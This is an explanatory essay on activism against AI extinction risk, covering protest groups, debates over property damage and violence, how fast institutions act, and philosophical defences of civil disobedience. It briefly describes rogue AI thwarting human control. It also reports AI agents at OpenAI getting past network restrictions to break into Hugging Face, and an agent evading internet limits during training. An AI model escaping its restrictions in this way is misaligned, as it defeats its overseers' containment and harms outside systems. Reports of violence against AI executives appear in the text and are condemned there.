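# Unilateral and Illegal Action in the Name of Preventing Existential Risk

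## What counts as unilateral action against existential risk, and who is debating it?

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. Some researchers add superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Most people who fear superintelligence work through institutional channels such as elections, legislation, regulation, courts, treaties and negotiation with companies. A small number have concluded that these channels will be too slow and have turned to unilateral action, which means acting on their own judgement without the agreement of the other people affected.

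People who fear that AI could cause an existential catastrophe have acted on that fear in very different ways. One man went on a hunger strike outside an AI company's headquarters. Activists blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. These acts have little in common besides the fear behind them, so it helps to sort them before asking whether any is justified.

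### Why some researchers expect extinction

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and then test what they do. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, describes the resulting worry in *Inkhaven* (2026), a list of essays he was thinking of writing. Tests can only show how a system behaves in the situations testers set up. Once in use, it will meet fundamentally new situations, and nobody knows how it will act in them. If it has objectives of its own, it may try to thwart human control to achieve them, and Krueger calls a system that does so rogue AI. A rogue superintelligence would be a danger to people if they were in its way and could not stop it, even if it did not hate them.

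Extinction might also come without any revolt. Companies can compete fastest by letting AI systems act in the world and acquire resources, and humans gradually lose control of events as a result. Krueger thinks competition among elites would eventually disempower even billionaires, so he expects extinction and not just a concentration of power. His *My last 7 blog posts* (2026) describes the natural end of the race as artificial beings that proliferate, diversify and radically reshape the world. He also rejects the common demand that people who warn of extinction first supply clear-cut evidence. Some AI companies share part of the concern. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as finding it "alarming" that the world seems set to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms.

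Others dispute all of this. A former believer explains in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* that he believed superintelligence was humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, until the work of the physicist David Deutsch changed his mind. He thinks the standard argument rests on a mistaken philosophy of knowledge, prediction and personhood, and his objection is not about computer chips or the pace of progress. Other sceptics regard AI as a "normal technology", a view that Krueger lists among those he finds "deeply, offensively wrong". No one has yet built a superintelligence, so neither side has the evidence that would settle the matter.

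### From lawful protest to violence

The mildest form of action is lawful protest. PauseAI, a network that wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, has mostly held small demonstrations outside AI companies' offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025). A hunger strike is much harder on the protester but can also be legal. Guido Reichstadter, who cofounded the group Stop AI, was one of three people who fasted outside AI companies' offices in September 2025. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that the group's strike lasted 30 days.

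Civil disobedience is open, conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy, and on most accounts it is nonviolent. The blockade of OpenAI's doors is an example. People who practise civil disobedience generally accept arrest, and Reichstadter told reporters outside the courthouse that he was willing to go to jail. Saboteurs, by contrast, usually hope to remain unidentified.

Property damage goes a step further than civil disobedience. The best-known cases come from the environmental movement, especially the arsons by activists associated with the Earth Liberation Front. In the AI debate, people have mostly just talked about property damage, though at least one person has lost a job over it. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a well-known 2023 statement on AI risk, hired the podcast host John Sherman to run its public engagement. It soon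 parted ways with him, after it came out that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. Violence against people is the most serious kind of action, and the attack on Altman's home would be an example if the courts uphold the charges.

Journalists and activists often speak of "direct action", which in the strict sense means trying to stop or disrupt something oneself instead of asking an authority to do so. A blockade fits because it physically keeps employees from getting to work. A hunger strike fits badly because it pressures a company but leaves the decision to the company. Levy uses the term more loosely and includes a monthly protest, the hunger strike and a subpoena that Altman received on stage at a public event. The subpoena made headlines, but it was an ordinary legal step in a criminal case. Transformer reports that someone from the public defender's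 office delivered it.

We also can't tell whether an act is unilateral from whether it is illegal, because that depends on who had a say in it, not on local law. A person who begins a hunger strike may consult nobody, even though the fast puts pressure on the company's staff and frightens the striker's family. Such a strike is unilateral but can be lawful. A mass sit-in is often illegal but not unilateral. Hundreds of people may debate the plan for weeks, vote on it and agree to follow common rules, and the police will still arrest them for trespass.

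The people at the sit-in have agreed with one another, but the employees they shut out have agreed to nothing, so their collective action is still unilateral towards everyone outside the group. The group's consent does provide a check, since a member with a reckless plan has to persuade colleagues who can refuse or raise the alarm. Stop AI's members raised the alarm in November 2025, when they feared that one of the group's founders had given up nonviolence, and even a hostile article in City Journal credits the group with alerting the police.

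Petitioning a parliament is an institutional channel rather than unilateral action because the parliament can refuse. This distinction applies to companies as well as activists. A company that builds a superintelligence on its own judgement exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, and almost none of them have agreed to it. Much of the activists' anger comes from this, but that doesn't by itself entitle them to act unilaterally too.

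### Is property damage violence?

Everyone in this debate agrees that assaulting a person is violence, but legal and dictionary definitions differ on whether breaking a window counts. Some people reserve the word for harm to human beings, because injuring someone is much graver than breaking something and English has no other word for the graver act. If "violence" also covers property damage, they argue, that moral distinction becomes harder to express.

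The case for a broader definition starts with how people see attacks on property. Many already call them violent, so a movement whose members burn down an empty office will look violent to them, and arguing about semantics will not repair its reputation. Nearly all environmentalists are peaceful, for example, but a small number of arsons and acts of sabotage were enough to bring the word "ecoterrorist" into common use.

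Attacks on property can also escalate. The law commonly allows people to defend their property with proportionate force, so an attack that targets only a building can end in a fight between people. Property damage can injure bystanders even when no one fights back, since an arsonist can hardly be sure a building is empty. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes the same point about computing infrastructure. Hospitals, emergency services and utilities depend on cloud providers and data centres that AI companies also use, so a disruption aimed at AI could spread to these services and kill people.

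Some of these reasons support a definition better than others. The public will see arson as violent, which is an excellent reason for a movement to avoid it, but that reason would hold even if the public were misusing the word. Escalation and danger to bystanders are more relevant to what the acts are, but both vary by degree. They are strong reasons for calling arson violent and almost absent for graffiti, which most people would call vandalism. One could count property damage as violent only when it involves force, which would exclude paint on a wall but still leave a grey area. Whichever definition one prefers, referring to "property damage" and "violence against people" separately at least keeps it clear what happened.

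The dispute over whether attacks on property count as violence has had little practical effect on the organised groups so far. Stop AI counts them as violence, so its nonviolence policy rules them out. PauseAI does not need to settle the question because it rejects all illegal action.

Governments enforce laws by coercion, so an activist who asks for a law is in some sense asking for coercion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a worldwide halt to superintelligence, addresses this at the start of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He recalls the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that every tax ultimately rests on a gun, then insists that there are two importantly different shapes of violence. Lawful force is coercion by a state under published rules that people can learn and obey. Critics who accuse Yudkowsky of calling for violence are usually talking about his support for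 lawful force, and he has repeatedly condemned private attacks.

### The groups and their critics

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group took its name from an open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Meindertsma still led the international organization in November 2025, according to Transformer. PauseAI says that it brings together citizens, civil society, politicians and industry, and that many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the industry.

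PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Its founder and executive director, as of April 2026, is Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard. At the time of the attack on Altman's home, she was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, which she described to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means". Her organisation prohibits violence and commits to obeying the law, which also rules out nonviolent illegal actions such as peaceful blockades.

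That difference split the movement. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men then launched Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer, which agrees with Elmore's, the leadership would not let them take illegal direct action, so they started a group that would.

Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation. It wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, whereas PauseAI asks for a pause. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's approach with that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate groups known for disruptive protest. Stop AI says on its website that nonviolent movements have historically reached their goals quickly once enough people cooperated. Stop AI itself is small.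 The news site The Register, quoted by Techdirt, counted four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025. Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, was interim leader that November, and by April 2026 the group had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore. She told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters even more after an attack, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

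The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky cofounded, seeks to stop the development of superintelligence through an international treaty rather than blockades. Nate Soares, who works there and also condemned the April attack, rejects the view that the danger justifies any action: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

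ControlAI and Evitable are two smaller groups in the debate. ControlAI lobbies politicians and organises no demonstrations. According to Transformer, its most notable success is a statement on extinction risk that British MPs and Lords signed. Krueger launched Evitable to inform and organise the public about the societal-scale risks of AI. In *Reflections on InkHaven* (2026), he says that the crisis may warrant "drastic actions like getting rid of AI computer chips". But he has also denounced attacks on AI companies and their staff, arguing that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent.

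Many critics doubt that this combination can last. They make two charges, often together. The first is about logic. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) summarises an essay by the commentator Jordan Schachtel, who asks what moral framework could allow people who expect extinction to do no more than write opinion pieces. The implication is that they would use force if they meant what they said. The second charge is about influence, and it holds even if the first fails. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, concedes that Elmore has never advocated violence, but thinks that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even when no one calls for violence. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and assigns moral and legal responsibility to those who preach what he regards as an apocalypse cult.

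Some of the critics also support the activists. Émile Torres, one of the most prominent opponents of the AI safety community, warned in 2025 that some of its members might start to talk about targeted killings, but has also been one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks that superintelligence will probably kill everyone if companies build it soon, defends most of the movement in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) but tells its members to stop calling AI developers murderers. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily conflate groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He advises engaging with the former because he thinks ignoring their concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, something worse.

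## Why do some activists say that institutions are too slow?

When Guido Reichstadter ended his hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, he wrote that AI companies were flourishing under the protection of "the corrupt and inept governments of this world", UnHerd reported. Many activists who have never broken a law share his impatience. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may cause a catastrophe within a few years.
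2. Laws and treaties strong enough to prevent it take longer than that.
3. Companies that are racing one another will not stop alone in the meantime.
4. Institutional channels will therefore fail.

Activists seldom set out in full the argument that institutions are too slow, but parts of it appear in their public statements. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike in 2025, later founded the movement Stop The AI Race. At its protest in San Francisco in November 2026, he said he feared that someone would build an AI able to endanger all of humanity before his niece learned to talk, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a marcher in London that month as saying that experts were warning of superintelligence within "as little as one or two years".

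Activists and some legislators agree that lawmaking is slow. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, a campaign group that wants to halt all development of the most capable AI models. He argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar complaint about a proposal to block state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a Washington panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

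At almost every protest, activists argue that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its rivals. In enikos.gr's Greek-language article *Stop The AI Race*, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who joined Trazzi's demonstration, says that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains a lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. He concludes that only a treaty can save the world from extinction.

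Reichstadter complains of corruption and ineptitude rather than slowness. A slow government may still act in time if the public pushes harder or the danger takes longer to arrive, but one that serves the companies might never act. Stop AI leaned towards the complaint about corruption in a press release that one of its organisers annotated in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). The group cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, and accused OpenAI and the US government of disregarding the will of the people. The organiser doubted that most Americans felt strongly about the matter yet, because people can answer a poll without committing to anything.

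There is some evidence for this kind of distrust. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) notes that some of the largest technology companies spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months. She cites surveys in which 17% of Americans trusted their government to do what is right most of the time, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. She also draws on Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, who calls the gap between fast technology and slow regulation a "tempo problem". But distrust alone does not show that institutions are too slow, which would require comparing the time they take to act with the time available.

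### How much time is there?

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters answer different questions. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave some of the earliest dates. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, he put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

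*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a median of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate prediction. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. They also use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

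None of these is a forecast of extinction. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 need not expect a catastrophe that year, because a general AI might remain under human control or take years to become a superintelligence. But a median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Someone whose median is 2050 may still think there is a real chance of AGI by 2032, so a society that wanted to be safe would have its laws in place before the early dates rather than the median ones.

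Confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is easily confused with confidence about when it will happen. In a 2024 press release, Stop AI put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99% and said some experts thought AGI could arrive that same year. The organiser defended the 99% by arguing that any control system will eventually fail, and that failures will build up "at some unknown rate" until, over a long enough period, they kill everyone. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish when this would happen. The organiser thought that AGI within a year made no sense, but told readers who did believe it that it was time to act. Legislators would have plenty of time to respond to a near-certain catastrophe two centuries away, but not to a 5% chance of one in three years.

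### How long do laws and treaties take?

Protesters often point to nuclear arms control as a model. In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, enikos.gr reported. That treaty is a discouraging precedent for people who want quick action, because governments did not sign it until 1968, 23 years after the United States used the first atomic bombs in 1945. By then five countries had nuclear weapons, and the treaty allowed them to keep their arsenals.

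The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example. Two chemists published the first warning about those chemicals in 1974, and governments signed the protocol in 1987. The European Union's AI Act took even less time. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlies ChatGPT, from August 2026.

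The table also shows each delay counted from 2023, when hundreds of researchers and several company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The last column is arithmetic and not a prediction.

| Case | Start | End | Delay | Same delay from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First atomic bombs, 1945 | Signature, 1968 | 23 years | 2046 |
| Montreal Protocol | First scientific warning, 1974 | Signature, 1987 | 13 years | 2036 |
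| EU AI Act | Formal proposal, 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, 2026 | About 5 years | 2028 |

If Clark's dates are right, all three would probably come too late. If the Metaculus dates are right, a law passed at the EU's pace would come in time, but a treaty at either historical pace would not. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, even a treaty as slow as the nuclear one would come slightly before the median date. Whether law takes too long therefore depends on which forecast is right, and people who disagree about it may not disagree about politics.

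The comparison can make institutions look both faster and slower than they are. The EU's five years are counted from a formal proposal, which came years after people had begun to worry about AI, so they understate the delay. The nuclear treaty also took two years to come into force after governments signed it. But the long delays were mostly the time governments took to treat a problem as urgent, and once they did, they could move quickly. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, although they had already been negotiating on and off for years before the crisis.

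Someone who fears superintelligence can reply that it may come with no warning that anyone survives. That is possible, but there was a smaller warning in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, later resigned, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The months that followed are therefore a fair test of how quickly companies and governments respond once alarmed.

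### Will companies stop on their own?

The best evidence that AI companies won't stop on their own is that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly what Davis describes, because a company that had publicly warned of serious danger still judged that it could not stop while its rivals continued.

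Anthropic's policy institute wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option to slow" or temporarily pause frontier development, in a post quoted by Robin Sloan, a novelist who wrote about the San Francisco protests. Supporting that option does not commit Anthropic to slowing down itself. Many heads of other companies made similar statements in the autumn of 2026, saying that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development. AP noted that it was unclear how much oversight they would accept in practice.

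The main result so far is an accord that Donald Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the situation to Russian roulette and, according to UnHerd, says it is "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to allow it.

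Companies did stop some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent slipped past internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

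These pauses show that a company can stop within days, far faster than any legislature can act, and that it will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But they were temporary responses to particular failures, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A two-week pause is compatible with the activists' claim that companies will not give up the race alone.

### What did governments do in 2026?

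In the United States, Congress produced many AI proposals but little agreement. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws.

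Some of these bills would do much of what activists want. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power matters to the argument about speed because an official could use it within a day, even if the law granting it took years to pass.

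The midterm elections in November improved the prospects of such bills. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump can still veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's summary of Trump's own legislative framework lists children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not loss of control over AI.

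States have moved faster. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, less than two years after it was introduced. It requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, but it does not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Whether law is too slow depends partly on the kind of law, since disclosure rules are much easier to pass than a ban.

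The federal government can also obstruct state legislation. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then sent the state's Senate majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote and plans to reintroduce the bill. His case supports both sides of the argument, since a single letter helped stop a popular bill, but its author was in a stronger position within months.

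Local voters have had more direct success against data centres, which house the computers that AI companies need. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 ballot measures passed in 2026 that restrict data centres, and Abrams wrote in June that fourteen states were considering moratoriums. Many of these voters care about water, electricity bills or noise and have no opinion about extinction. Their votes restrict where companies build, so a company that loses one site can look for another.

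Europe's record is mixed. The EU's new powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties have little to do with superintelligence, so the delay is weaker evidence for the activists' claim than it looks. Britain is a clearer example of inaction. The government's September update on AI listed no frontier AI bill, and a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive legislation a week later.

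The United States and China, whose cooperation a treaty would need most, have at least begun to talk. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, but its details were still unsettled when they met again on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety at that meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the US treasury secretary's statement that they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

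The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A hotline and a promise about weapons are useful, but neither limits what companies may build, and Trump's speech suggests that a treaty to do so is unlikely while he is president.

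Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for legislation. Irreplaceable's education fund and three other groups have asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing and releasing new models. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by knowingly building systems that pose catastrophic risks, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. A judge could order a halt sooner than Congress could legislate one. But the groups would first have to persuade the court that it can act now on a danger from future models, and the companies could appeal.

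Institutions responded to the alarms of 2026 within months, mostly with proposals, disclosure rules and talks, but no government has adopted a binding limit on superintelligence. Someone who expects catastrophe by 2028 has good reason to think a binding limit will come too late, while to someone who expects AGI in the 2040s, the same record looks like the early stage of a normal political response.

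### Would anything else be faster?

Even if the pessimists are right that institutional channels will probably fail, it doesn't follow that anyone should abandon them, because the alternatives may not work any better. Two further questions are whether the failure of institutions would make lawbreaking a morally acceptable last resort, and whether violence could achieve anything.

Stop AI's press release said that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading AI companies' offices and data centres. The organiser who annotated the release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* claimed far less, calling a blockade a doable way to cause OpenAI trouble and attract attention. The organiser wrote that actually stopping AI would require many communities to work together to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware. That is a mass political movement, and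 there is no obvious reason to expect one to be quicker than a legislature.

The race between companies makes the problem worse. Activists argue that no company will stop voluntarily because of replaceability, the claim that if one person, company or site stops, others will do the same work. But this claim applies equally to a company that is forced to stop. By the same reasoning, if protesters slowed down OpenAI, Anthropic would pull ahead. Davis asks for a treaty, which is consistent with this reasoning.

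Most groups that use direct action ultimately need governments to act. Only governments could impose and enforce the permanent ban that Stop AI wants. Pull The Plug, a British group whose members disrupt industry events, calls on the government to regulate AI in its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*. One of its members, a bartender named Emma, told a reporter that she wanted to show people they didn't have to feel powerless. Disruption of this kind can't bypass slow institutions but can at best speed them up, and it can also give them a reason to stop listening.

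Suppose lawful campaigning has a 10% chance of producing a ban in time, and a series of blockades would add two percentage points by drawing attention to the danger. If the blockades also alienated enough voters and legislators to subtract four points, the chance of a ban would fall to 8%, so the activists would have made institutional failure more likely even though they were right to expect it.

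## Is peaceful lawbreaking justified, and how have courts treated it?

Whether a blockade is wrong depends on more than whether it would work. Citizens may be entitled to protest even if they will probably fail, and a successful protest can still wrong the people it obstructs. Philosophers writing about peaceful lawbreaking have mostly had racial segregation and the Vietnam War in mind. Courts decide the narrower question of whether a protester who broke the law has a legal defence. Stop AI's members raised both the moral and the legal question in February 2025, when they chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and said they were trying to save everyone's lives.

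### Rawls's conditions

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the most influential account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He was thinking of a democracy that is mostly just but still commits some serious wrongs. In such a society, he argued, a minority may break the law in order to address the majority and appeal to principles of justice that the majority already accepts. His account has five main conditions:

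1. The protest opposes a serious and clear injustice.
2. The protesters act publicly.
3. They use no violence.
4. They have tried ordinary political appeals in good faith, and further appeals look futile.
5. They accept the legal consequences.

The condition about injustice is the hardest for a blockade over AI to meet. Rawls wanted the wrong to be clear enough for most citizens to recognise, as when a government denies a minority the vote. He left most disputes over economic policy to ordinary politics because they depend on complicated theories and facts that people can reasonably interpret differently. A forecast of extinction looks more like the economic dispute, because the harm has not happened and AI researchers disagree about how likely it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance of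 extinction or something similarly bad, but more than a third gave at least 10%.

Activists can reply that the risk itself is the injustice. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd wrongs the people in it even if the bullet misses. At a press conference before the Stop AI trial, Krueger said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). If the survey's 5% is even roughly right, the companies are exposing everyone to a danger that no regulator would accept from an airliner. This is a good reply, and it means that activists need not prove a catastrophe is coming. But it doesn't make the injustice clear in Rawls's sense, because someone who puts the risk near zero won't agree that the companies are endangering anyone.

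Stop AI's record on publicity is mixed. The group announced the date, time and purpose of its October 2024 blockade beforehand. But it invited people to "a legal protest" at OpenAI on 22 February 2025, and those who came saw members chain a door shut. The members acted in daylight and stayed until the police arrived, which made it clear who was responsible.

Sitting in a doorway is about as nonviolent as obstruction can be. A padlocked chain is a little different because it could block the exit in a fire, when a seated protester could get up and move. Nobody was hurt, and it would be a big stretch to call the chain violent, but a careful protester still wouldn't use one.

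Rawls did not require protesters to try every lawful route before breaking the law, and he allowed that when a wrong is extreme enough, they need not try any. Whether lawful routes had become futile by February 2025 depends mostly on how soon one expects superintelligence. But Stop AI's later choices count against the claim that they had, because the group turned to a lawful route that was already open then. In June 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, the organiser whom a jury had just convicted over the chained door, said the group was shifting its focus from AI executives to San Francisco's legislators. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

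Kaufmyn met the condition of accepting the consequences. On the day her trial opened, she said she was "willing to accept the consequences" and guessed that she would get about 30 days in jail if convicted. Her plea of not guilty was consistent with this, because a protester can accept a court's authority and still try to persuade it. Rawls also thought judges should take into account that civil disobedience is conscientious, and reduce or sometimes suspend the sentence.

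### Wider defences of disobedience

Many philosophers think Rawls's conditions are too strict. In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Kimberley Brownlee focuses on the protesters rather than their cause. She argues that people have a moral right to civil disobedience if they hold their conviction consistently, judge others by it as they judge themselves, accept the risks of acting on it and try to explain it to people who disagree. In her view, this right can protect them even when they are mistaken. She also doubts that they must give advance notice, because the police could then prevent the protest before anyone hears its message.

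Brownlee's account fits Kaufmyn well. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that she had served short jail terms over several decades for protests about nuclear disarmament, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine, so it would be hard to call her insincere. Disagreement among experts also matters less for Brownlee than for Rawls, because the right she defends does not depend on the forecast being correct. But that right covers only restrained acts that communicate something, and an act can fall within it and still be wrong. Brownlee would find it much harder to defend protesters who kept an office shut for months, however sincere they were.

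Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Philosophers often say that citizens should obey the law because they owe one another fairness, justice and help in an emergency. Delmas argues that the same obligations can require people to resist the law when it protects serious injustice. She also defends some disobedience that Rawls would not have counted as civil. People who hid fugitives from slavery acted secretly and tried to avoid arrest, and turning themselves in would have helped nobody. A modern counterpart might be an AI company employee who leaks evidence that managers are concealing a danger.

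Delmas's argument from the duty to help in an emergency supports doing something about the risk of extinction from AI more strongly than it supports blocking an office door. Most people accept that a passer-by should trespass to pull a child out of a pond, but the passer-by can see the child and can get her out. A person who blocks an office door cannot point to anyone the blockade rescued, and the duty to rescue is weaker when the attempt is less likely to work.

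### May a minority act on a disputed forecast?

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, examined a very similar problem in the 1980s, when protesters in Europe were blocking bases that were to house American nuclear missiles. His essay "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" separated protests against injustice from protests against bad policy. Civil rights marchers said the majority was violating the rights of a minority, while most antinuclear protesters said the missiles endangered everyone, including the people who wanted them. Dworkin thought the antinuclear protesters could justifiably break the law to make the majority listen and reconsider. He found it much harder to justify lawbreaking that tries to make a policy too burdensome to continue, because the protesters impose their view of the common interest on everybody else.

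Fear of superintelligence is mostly of this second sort, since extinction would kill AI executives too. On Dworkin's view, whether a sit-in is defensible can depend on its purpose. A two-hour blockade that ends in arrest and a news story is an appeal to the public. Stop AI's 2024 plan to halt AI development with repeated blockades was closer to coercion. Its organisers said they would return to OpenAI's gate after each arrest until a court held them in custody.

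The objection is also stronger because other groups could use the same principle. People who blockade abortion clinics believe they are preventing mass killing, and animal rights activists believe something similar about farms. A rule that lets people shut down a lawful business whenever they believe it will cause enough deaths would protect all of them. A supporter of Stop AI may answer that its forecast is better founded, but every group says this about its own beliefs, and a democracy needs some way to decide between them.

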